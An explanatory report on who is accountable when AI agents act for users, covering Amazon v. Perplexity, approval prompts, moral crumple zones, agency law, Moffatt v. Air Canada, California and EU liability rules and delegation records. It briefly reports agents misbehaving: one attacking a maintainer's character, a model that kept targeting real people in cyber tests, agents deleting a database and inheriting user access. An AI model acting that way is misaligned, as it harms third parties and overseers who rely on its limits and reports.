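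A public contact address could expose a user to harassment. Shambaugh himself withheld clues about the operator's identity because he didn't want to start a witch hunt. Many people also use an agent to have fewer messages to answer.

A provider can protect the user's identity by forwarding messages through a relay address. The user only has to answer questions and complaints that the agent can't settle. If she is on a plane, the agent can tell the organiser when she will land. If she isn't willing to be contacted at all, she shouldn't have an agent make arrangements that other people depend on.

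A relay address works only if a provider runs one. OpenClaw runs on people's own computers, so no company can shut down every agent that uses it. MJ Rathbun's operator also switched between models from several companies, so none of them saw everything the agent did. For agents like this, the website where they have accounts may be the only organisation able to require a human contact.

### The customer's permission and Amazon's refusal

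Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian law. In March 2026, a district court temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping assistant from customers' Amazon accounts. The court found that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's authorisation, even with the customer's permission.

On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the decision depended on how the assistant works. It sends screenshots from the customer's computer to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions for using the site. Perplexity's servers don't communicate directly with Amazon's, so the court held that the customer, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's computers. EFF, a digital rights group that filed a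 brief in the case, agrees, arguing that users operate the tool.

Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026) reported that the ruling stayed in place in September. The latest decision is more favourable to Amazon. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported on 1 December that a federal judge had cut parts of Amazon's amended lawsuit but allowed its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed, though Amazon still has to prove them.

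The August ruling left open whether a customer can authorise an agent that Amazon has banned, because the court didn't need to settle that to decide who had accessed the computers. It also left open contract claims, such as breach of Amazon's terms of service. The court warned that its conclusion might differ for an agent with more autonomy, or one whose company's servers contact the website directly.

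Whether an agent ought to respect a refusal depends partly on what the refusal protects. Amazon sells to the public, so it loses little when a customer's agent buys something she could have bought herself. If she is blind and can't easily use the site without an agent, she has a strong claim to use one. That claim rests on her need for access and the small burden on Amazon, not on her approval of the purchase. Matplotlib's refusal deserves more respect because it protects volunteers' time and an opportunity for beginners.

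### Why the user's approval is not enough

A person who consents gives up only their own claims. The traveller can accept the risk of losing her own $300, but she can't accept, on the organiser's behalf, the risk that a wrong arrival time will disrupt the conference. The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun had given it broad permission to respond as it liked, but Shambaugh had not given it permission to research him and attack his character. Other people have also lost out without consenting, including someone whom an agent removed from a gym's waiting list.

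This argument is consistent with people emailing strangers every day without asking for consent, because anyone who publishes an address has accepted a normal number of ordinary messages from people who can be held responsible for them. An agent that discloses its role, limits its demands and provides a human contact mostly stays within what the recipient has accepted. An agent that sends hundreds of enquiries or impersonates its user goes beyond that and would need the recipient's own agreement.

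The user's approval is still a useful check on details such as the arrival time, though she may overlook mistakes that affect only the organiser. Developers can't count on the agent to protect the organiser either. In October 2026, AISI reported that telling Anthropic's Mythos 5 that its target was a real person unconnected to the test did not lower its rate of attack, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. The research covered only cybersecurity tests, so it doesn't show how an agent would behave when writing to an organiser, but it does show that a model can have the relevant fact about a third party and act as if it made no difference. The developer should therefore build the disclosure, the limit on messages and the human contact into the harness, so that they don't depend on the model's judgement or the user's approval.

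## Who is accountable for what a user proxy does

Suppose the traveller has two non-refundable $300 bookings in the same week, one for the conference and one for a friend's wedding. She asks the agent to rebook the conference trip, and it cancels the wedding flight by mistake. Explaining the error, preventing another and bearing the loss may fall to different people. The firm that built the agent can probably explain the error best, even if the traveller ends up paying for it.

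The agent can't bear the loss, because it has no money and nobody can sue it. Clatterbuck and colleagues also give a moral reason not to hold it accountable. They argue that an agent can be accountable for an action only if it understands what makes the action right or wrong, and they don't expect AI systems to have that understanding soon. Responsibility therefore has to rest with people and companies.

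### What each party knew, controlled and gained

Suppose a travel company buys the agent from a software firm and offers it to its customers. The software firm built the agent around another company's language model. The travel company is the deployer and the software firm is the developer.

| | Knew | Controlled | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Which flight she meant, but not how the agent would choose | Her instruction, her answer to any prompt and the settings she found | About half an hour of her time |
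| Deployer | That many customers have several bookings | Which tools the agent could use, and its default settings | A booking fee |
| Developer | How often the agent confused bookings in trials | The harness, the cancellation tool and the wording of the prompt | A licence fee |
| Model provider | How often the model misreads instructions, but nothing about this trip | The model's training and updates | A usage charge |

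Blame depends mainly on knowledge and control. If the developer saw the agent confuse bookings in trials and released it anyway, the developer is far more to blame than the model provider, which never saw the cancellation tool. A developer that ran no trials can't use ignorance as an excuse, since it could easily have found the problem.

Gain matters more for deciding who should pay. If 1% of a company's trips end in a $300 mistake, the company can compensate every affected customer by adding $3 to each fee, whereas a traveller who isn't compensated loses $300 at once. That is a reason for the company to pay even when nobody was at fault.

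The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed placing the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. On the earlier figures, a prompt takes 50 cents' worth of the traveller's time and prevents an average loss of $0.41. Suppose that, for two cents, the developer could instead have software compare the booking's dates with the conference invitation. This check would stop half of the wrong cancellations and prevent an average loss of $1.50. Having to pay for mistakes would give the developer a strong reason to add the check, but it has much less reason if the traveller has to pay whenever she clicked "approve".

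Calabresi's rule sometimes makes the traveller responsible. If she typed the wrong date, she could have avoided the mistake more easily than anyone else. A traveller who runs OpenClaw on her own computer and gives it her airline password has also taken on much of the deployer's control and the responsibility that comes with it.

### Approving, ignoring the prompt or leaving it to a model

If the traveller clicked "approve", her share of the responsibility depends on what the prompt showed her. If it read "Cancel Friday's flight to Lisbon and lose $300", she could have caught the mistake, because she knew the wedding was in Lisbon. She then shares the responsibility with the developer, whose agent proposed cancelling the wrong flight. If it read "Allow the agent to use the cancellation tool?", she couldn't tell which flight the agent would cancel, so she hardly made a decision about the wedding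 flight.

If she ignored the prompt, the system's rule for unanswered prompts determined what happened next. An agent that cancels after ten minutes without an answer carries out a decision the developer made for her. Refusing to cancel by default preserves the wedding flight, but the new conference fare may rise by $80 while the agent waits. It is fair for her to pay the extra $80 if she knew the agent might need her, but the travel company should pay it if it had promised she could switch off her phone.

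If a model reviewer was on, she may never have seen a prompt. If she chose the reviewer after a fair explanation of how often it fails, she accepted some risk of ordinary mistakes. But the company that built the reviewer decided what information it receives. A reviewer that can't read the confirmation emails can't tell the two bookings apart, so the company could have foreseen this failure. Her responsibility is smaller still if the reviewer was on by default.

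Taking the user out of the decision can make accountability clearer, because the companies can't point to a click from the traveller and have to explain their own choices.

### Moral crumple zones

The user is easy to blame because a click leaves a record with one person's name and a time on it, while the decisions behind the prompt may involve dozens of people over many months. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a pattern in which people blame a human operator for a failure the operator had little power to prevent. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a person in a moral crumple zone absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

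One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained from the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators relied on misleading readings and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had chosen to keep the reactor running rather than shut it down to fix a pipe that had caused trouble for weeks. Yet within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects that the human-error explanation left out the people who designed the control room and ran the plant.

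The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people, is closer to the problem with approval prompts. Under certification standards, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take control, so if the handover goes badly, only the pilot can have failed. A developer can create the same situation by requiring only that an agent ask before cancelling a flight. If the agent asks about the wrong flight and the traveller approves, the software has met its specification and the traveller appears to be at fault.

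Tesla came even closer to an approval prompt in 2015, when it proposed that drivers approve an automated lane change by clicking the turn signal. Elon Musk, its chief executive, insisted that drivers were not "abdicating responsibility". The click would have kept the driver responsible for a manoeuvre the car had planned.

People don't always blame the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had not delivered the dose. The press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the story became public only after months of investigation, and that the technicians couldn't have known about the malfunction. This suggests that a prompt with a little information may hurt the user's reputation more than no prompt. A user who approves a booking after seeing its number looks careless, even if she had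 no practical way to know which trip it was for.

Clatterbuck and colleagues are more willing to hold a supervisor responsible. They discuss a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on autopilot hit a truck that its sensors had missed. They argue that it could make sense to hold the driver accountable if the driver had been told to supervise and was ready to take over. In a crash the same year involving a Google car, the passenger had no supervisory role, so they place at least part of the responsibility on Google. But Elish's cases show that a company can tell someone to supervise without making it possible, and people are bad at taking over suddenly from a machine that usually works.

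Whether it is fair to blame a user for approving an agent's mistake depends on what a reasonable person could have done with the same prompt. If most attentive users would have approved the wrong flight, the fault more likely lies in the prompt than with the traveller. But common behaviour isn't always reasonable. We blame drivers who crash while looking at their phones, even though many drivers do it.

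Blaming someone who is at fault can also leave part of an accident unexplained. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking down. The driver was at fault for not watching the road, but the car's software had also failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the vehicle's own automatic braking. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber.

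### Tracking and tracing

Elish describes how blame goes wrong but doesn't offer a test for real control. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed one with two conditions in 2018. They were writing about autonomous weapons but also applied the conditions to self-driving cars.

The first condition, tracking, requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, so that it would act differently if those reasons were different. Software that learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow fails this condition. It was right about most photographs but would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. An agent that always cancels the first booking it finds has the same defect. It succeeds whenever the conference flight happens to come first, but it isn't responding to which trip the traveller wants to change.

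Tracing, the second condition, requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible. They needn't be in control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be unable to steer, but we can trace the crash back to the decision to drink before driving.

An approval prompt is supposed to help the agent track the user's reasons. A developer could test this by comparing how often users approve ticket cancellations they want with how often they approve ones they don't. If users approve 98% of the cancellations they want and 86% of those they don't, the outcome depends only slightly on what they want, because the agent usually cancels the ticket either way.

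Prompts can also fail the tracing condition. For example, the developer's engineers may know that the agent sometimes confuses bookings but assume that users will catch the mistake, while the traveller knows that her approval counts but believes the agent is reliable. In that case, no one both understands the weakness and accepts responsibility for the result. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar gap between the programmers of a weapon and the commanders who deploy it.

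The developer could close the gap by adding a warning, such as "You have two flights this week". It could also make one manager answerable for wrong cancellations and give that manager the power to withdraw the tool. Both conditions can be met without a prompt. If the traveller selects the conference booking herself and the tool can cancel only that one, the agent tracks her reasons and the decision traces back to her.

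The two conditions are a limited guide to accountability. They don't specify whose reasons the agent should track, so an agent that steers travellers towards flights with a high commission could satisfy the first condition by tracking its provider's reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can have meaningful control over a system and still use it badly. The conditions also help establish whether anyone is responsible, but they don't show how to divide $300 among four parties.

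### Whether copying the user makes her responsible

Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that developers can shift responsibility through how they design an agent. In their view, when an agent is well aligned with its user, the two act together, and the user can share responsibility for what it does. A user can justifiably disown insults her agent sends if they are completely out of character for her, and she may also be able to disown its actions if it takes risks she would never take. By this reasoning, an agent that copies her attitude to risk gives her more of the responsibility than a tool whose attitude the developer has fixed.

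Suppose the agent is 95% sure which flight is for the conference. A bold traveller would cancel, while a cautious one would check first. If an agent that has copied the bold traveller cancels the wrong flight, it seems fair that she should share responsibility, because she would have taken the same gamble.

But suppose the agent inferred her boldness from years of last-minute bookings and never told her. It resembles her just as closely, though she hasn't decided how sure it should be before it acts. Now suppose she instead uses an off-the-shelf tool and picks its "bold" setting after reading that it cancels the wrong booking on one trip in 100. The developer fixed the tool's attitude to risk, but she is more responsible for this tool than for the agent that secretly copied her, because she made an informed choice. Resemblance is at most evidence of what she would have chosen.

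The developer can blame a mistake on the user's attitude to risk only if that attitude contributed to it. If the agent misread a date and picked the wrong flight with 99.9% confidence, it would have cancelled that flight for a cautious traveller too, so the user's boldness doesn't explain the error.

A developer whose agent copies the user's attitude to risk must still decide whether to limit the copying. Clatterbuck and colleagues list seven designs between full deference to the user and a single attitude for everyone, including one that copies the user only within limits. A developer that sets no limits is responsible for that choice, particularly when others could suffer, because the user's willingness to take risks does not justify harm to them.

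### Agency law when the agent is software

In law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else, called the principal. Suppose the traveller hires a human travel agent, who cancels the wedding flight. If the traveller had led the airline to believe that the agent could manage her bookings, the airline can usually treat the cancellation as hers under the doctrine of apparent authority. She can then try to recover the $300 from the agent for exceeding her instructions.

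Only the first half of this applies to software. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's influential summary of US law, excludes computer programs from the definition of an agent. It treats them as instruments of the people who use them, even when they malfunction unexpectedly. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every US state has adopted, uses the term "electronic agent" but gives programs no legal personality. It allows them to form contracts even if no person reviewed what they did.

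These rules are in force, and they give the airline good grounds to treat the cancellation as the traveller's. She can't recover anything from the program, so she needs a claim against one of the companies, and their terms of service may limit what she can recover.

She might argue that the travel company was her legal agent, since a company can be one even if its software can't. The company would then have to follow her instructions and take reasonable care. The argument is stronger if the company offered to manage her travel than if it only sold her a tool. Courts haven't yet settled how this argument applies to AI agents.

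### The chatbot that misled a passenger

Companies have less success when they try to disclaim responsibility for their own software. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Air Canada's website chatbot told Moffatt that passengers could claim the lower bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36. The airline refused the refund because its policy didn't allow claims after travel.

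In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal case, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. He ordered Air Canada to pay $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02.

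The airline also argued that Moffatt should have checked the chatbot's answer, which linked to a page with the correct policy. Rivers rejected this argument, seeing no reason for a customer to trust one part of the website more than another. The ruling is a useful precedent for approval prompts, since a company might also argue that the right information was one click away.

The decision is still a weak precedent. It comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, which, as Business Law Today points out, isn't a court. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the lawyer Barry Sookman describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier cases about automated tools. Air Canada also relied on contract terms that it never submitted as evidence, so a company that did submit its terms might do better. Clatterbuck and colleagues think that a disclaimer would probably have protected the airline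 but reduced its customers' trust.

Customers can't hold a company to everything its chatbot produces. Moffatt won partly because it was reasonable to believe the chatbot. Clatterbuck and colleagues contrast that case with one in which a user tricked a car dealership's chatbot into offering a new car for $1, and the dealership didn't have to honour the offer.

*Moffatt* would help the traveller if the airline's chatbot had wrongly told her that the wedding ticket was refundable. The outcome is less clear if the chatbot told her agent this and the agent then cancelled the ticket without asking her. The airline could argue that relying on the chatbot was unreasonable because the agent had the actual fare conditions in her mailbox and could read them in full, even if she might have skimmed past them herself.

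### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has made part of this reasoning law. Assembly Bill 316 added section 1714.46 to the California Civil Code. In lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by AI, the section bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" the AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted" and says it took effect on 1 January 2026.

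The statute removes a defence without creating a new right to compensation. The traveller still has to prove her case, and the company can still present evidence that it didn't cause the harm, that it couldn't have foreseen it, or that others were at fault. According to an analysis published by the California Legislature, senators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence it leaves available.

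So a travel company in California can't argue that the agent cancelled the flight by itself, but it can argue that the traveller approved the cancellation. If a court finds her 40% at fault, she recovers $180 of her $300 loss. Her approval may become more useful to the company as a defence now that it can't blame the software, which gives Elish's warning some legal force.

The word "used" also covers the traveller. If the organiser sued her over a false arrival time, she couldn't defend herself by saying her agent had made it up. She could still argue that she had no reason to expect the mistake, or that the developer was more at fault.

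### Europe's new rules on defective software

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof of fault. It expressly treats software as a product. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which did not make clear whether software counted as a product.

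The developer of the trip agent would be its manufacturer. The model provider could also be liable, as the maker of a defective component. A deployer that only offers the agent to customers usually isn't a manufacturer, unless it sells the agent under its own brand or substantially modifies it. Free, open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt.

The traveller still probably couldn't use the directive to recover her $300. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data that people don't use professionally. A wasted fare is a purely financial loss, which the directive doesn't cover on its own. The user who lost 15 years of family photographs to Claude Cowork would have a better claim. The company whose live database Replit's agent deleted would not, because it used the data professionally and only individuals can claim.

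When a claim does fall within the directive and the injured person has shown that it is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and it can presume a defect if the company refuses. Companies can't exclude this liability in their terms of service. But a court may reduce the compensation if the injured person was also at fault, so in Europe too, a careless approval could count against the user.

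### The SAFE AI Act and other American proposals

In the United States, federal lawmakers have proposed placing more of the liability on developers. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, announced the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on 19 November. The Act, outlined by two Democrats and one Republican, would set safety requirements for frontier AI and let states adopt stronger ones.

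*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reports that the Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, but that it was still a discussion draft in early December. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 have to start again, so the clause is some way from becoming law.

A clause of this kind would matter most to people like Shambaugh, who could pursue the model's developer instead of an anonymous operator. It would also help the conference organiser if the agent ran on a model the Act covers. The traveller isn't a third party to her own errand, so she would need another way to recover her $300.

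The AI LEAD Act, which two senators introduced in September 2025, treats users differently. The bill defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system, including for personal purposes, so the traveller would be a deployer herself. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* explains that deployers would face liability mainly if they substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Otherwise, they could usually ask a court to dismiss the claim if the developer was available and able to pay.

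Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 discussion draft would make developers and deployers jointly liable when both contributed to the harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (2026). Joint liability normally lets an injured person collect full damages from either party. If the trip agent's developer went bankrupt, a travel company that had modified the agent might have to pay the developer's share as well as its own.

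### Records that make blame traceable

All these rules depend on whether someone can find out what happened. The most basic record is a log of the agent's actions, which the harness should produce because a model's own account of why it cancelled a flight may be wrong. To explain a mistaken cancellation, an investigator would need to know which bookings the agent had found, which version of the model was running, what the prompt displayed and who had chosen each setting.

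Logs are more useful for explaining single mistakes than gradual changes. A commentary on the legal website Mondaq describes a hypothetical customer-service agent that handles some cases in an unexpected way for six months. The developer made reasonable design choices, the monitoring team was looking for other problems, and the company's policies didn't cover this one. A complete log would show every action, but it wouldn't make it obvious who should have noticed the problem.

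A log also can't show what the agent was allowed to do unless somebody recorded that beforehand. One way to record it is a signed delegation, a digital document that identifies the user and the agent, lists what the agent may do and states when the permission expires. For example, the traveller could authorise the agent to cancel one numbered booking and spend up to $400 on a replacement, until 6 p.m. on Friday. The signature lets others check that nobody has changed these terms.

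The delegation should also keep the agent's identity separate from the user's. Otherwise, the agent can inherit the user's access, as Amazon's Kiro did. OAuth, a widely used standard for giving one service access to another, has had an extension since 2020 that can record both the user and whoever is acting for them.

A precise delegation can change who bears the loss. If the airline receives one that covers only the conference booking, it can't reasonably believe the agent has authority to cancel the wedding flight, so the traveller has a good argument that the cancellation doesn't bind her. Vague permission is convenient for the user, but it mostly protects everyone else when something goes wrong. If the traveller had signed a delegation to "manage my bookings", the airline could rely on it.

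Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, creates a similar record for payments, using signed documents called mandates. In the version first published, a user who is present signs a mandate for the exact purchase. If she will be absent, she signs an intent mandate in advance, which sets out what the agent may buy and when the permission expires. The card network and the bank receive a separate payment mandate, which states that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

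The presence marker helps separate two kinds of dispute. If the traveller was present and signed for a $380 ticket to Lisbon, she will find it hard to argue that the agent chose the destination without her. If she was absent, the question is whether the ticket fits her earlier instructions. An intent mandate for "a flight under $400" would cover a ticket for the wrong week unless the mandate also included the dates.

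US credit card law makes the wording more important. It limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but only if whoever used the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. A traveller who signed a broad mandate will struggle to show that her agent had no authority. A payment mandate wouldn't have helped with the wedding flight, because cancelling a non-refundable ticket involves no payment. The developer needs a delegation that covers cancellations as well as purchases.

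### What a record of approval does not prove

Suppose the log shows that someone approved the cancellation from the traveller's account at 14:02. This is good evidence that the system displayed a prompt and received a click. It doesn't establish that she clicked, since a colleague may have been using her laptop. It also doesn't establish that she read the prompt, and measured rates of inattention are too high to assume she did.

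The text on the screen may also differ from the action that follows. In Anthropic's experiment with testers, the prompt displayed a dangerous command while a harmless one ran. A software error or an attack could cause the reverse. A useful record therefore stores both the prompt the user saw and the command the harness executed.

Even a user who reads an accurate prompt may lack the knowledge to judge it. The Mondaq commentary describes people who approve without enough time, context or expertise as the loop's "decorative trim". Storing how long the prompt was on the screen can help show that a user didn't read it, for example if she approved it after half a second. It can't show that she did read it, because a user who took a minute to approve may have been doing something else.

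Her approval also isn't evidence that the developer tested the prompt, or that the deployer had a good reason to let the agent cancel every booking in her account. To judge whether her click was careless, a court or an insurer could ask the developer for its trial results, including how many users approved the wrong flight on the same screen.
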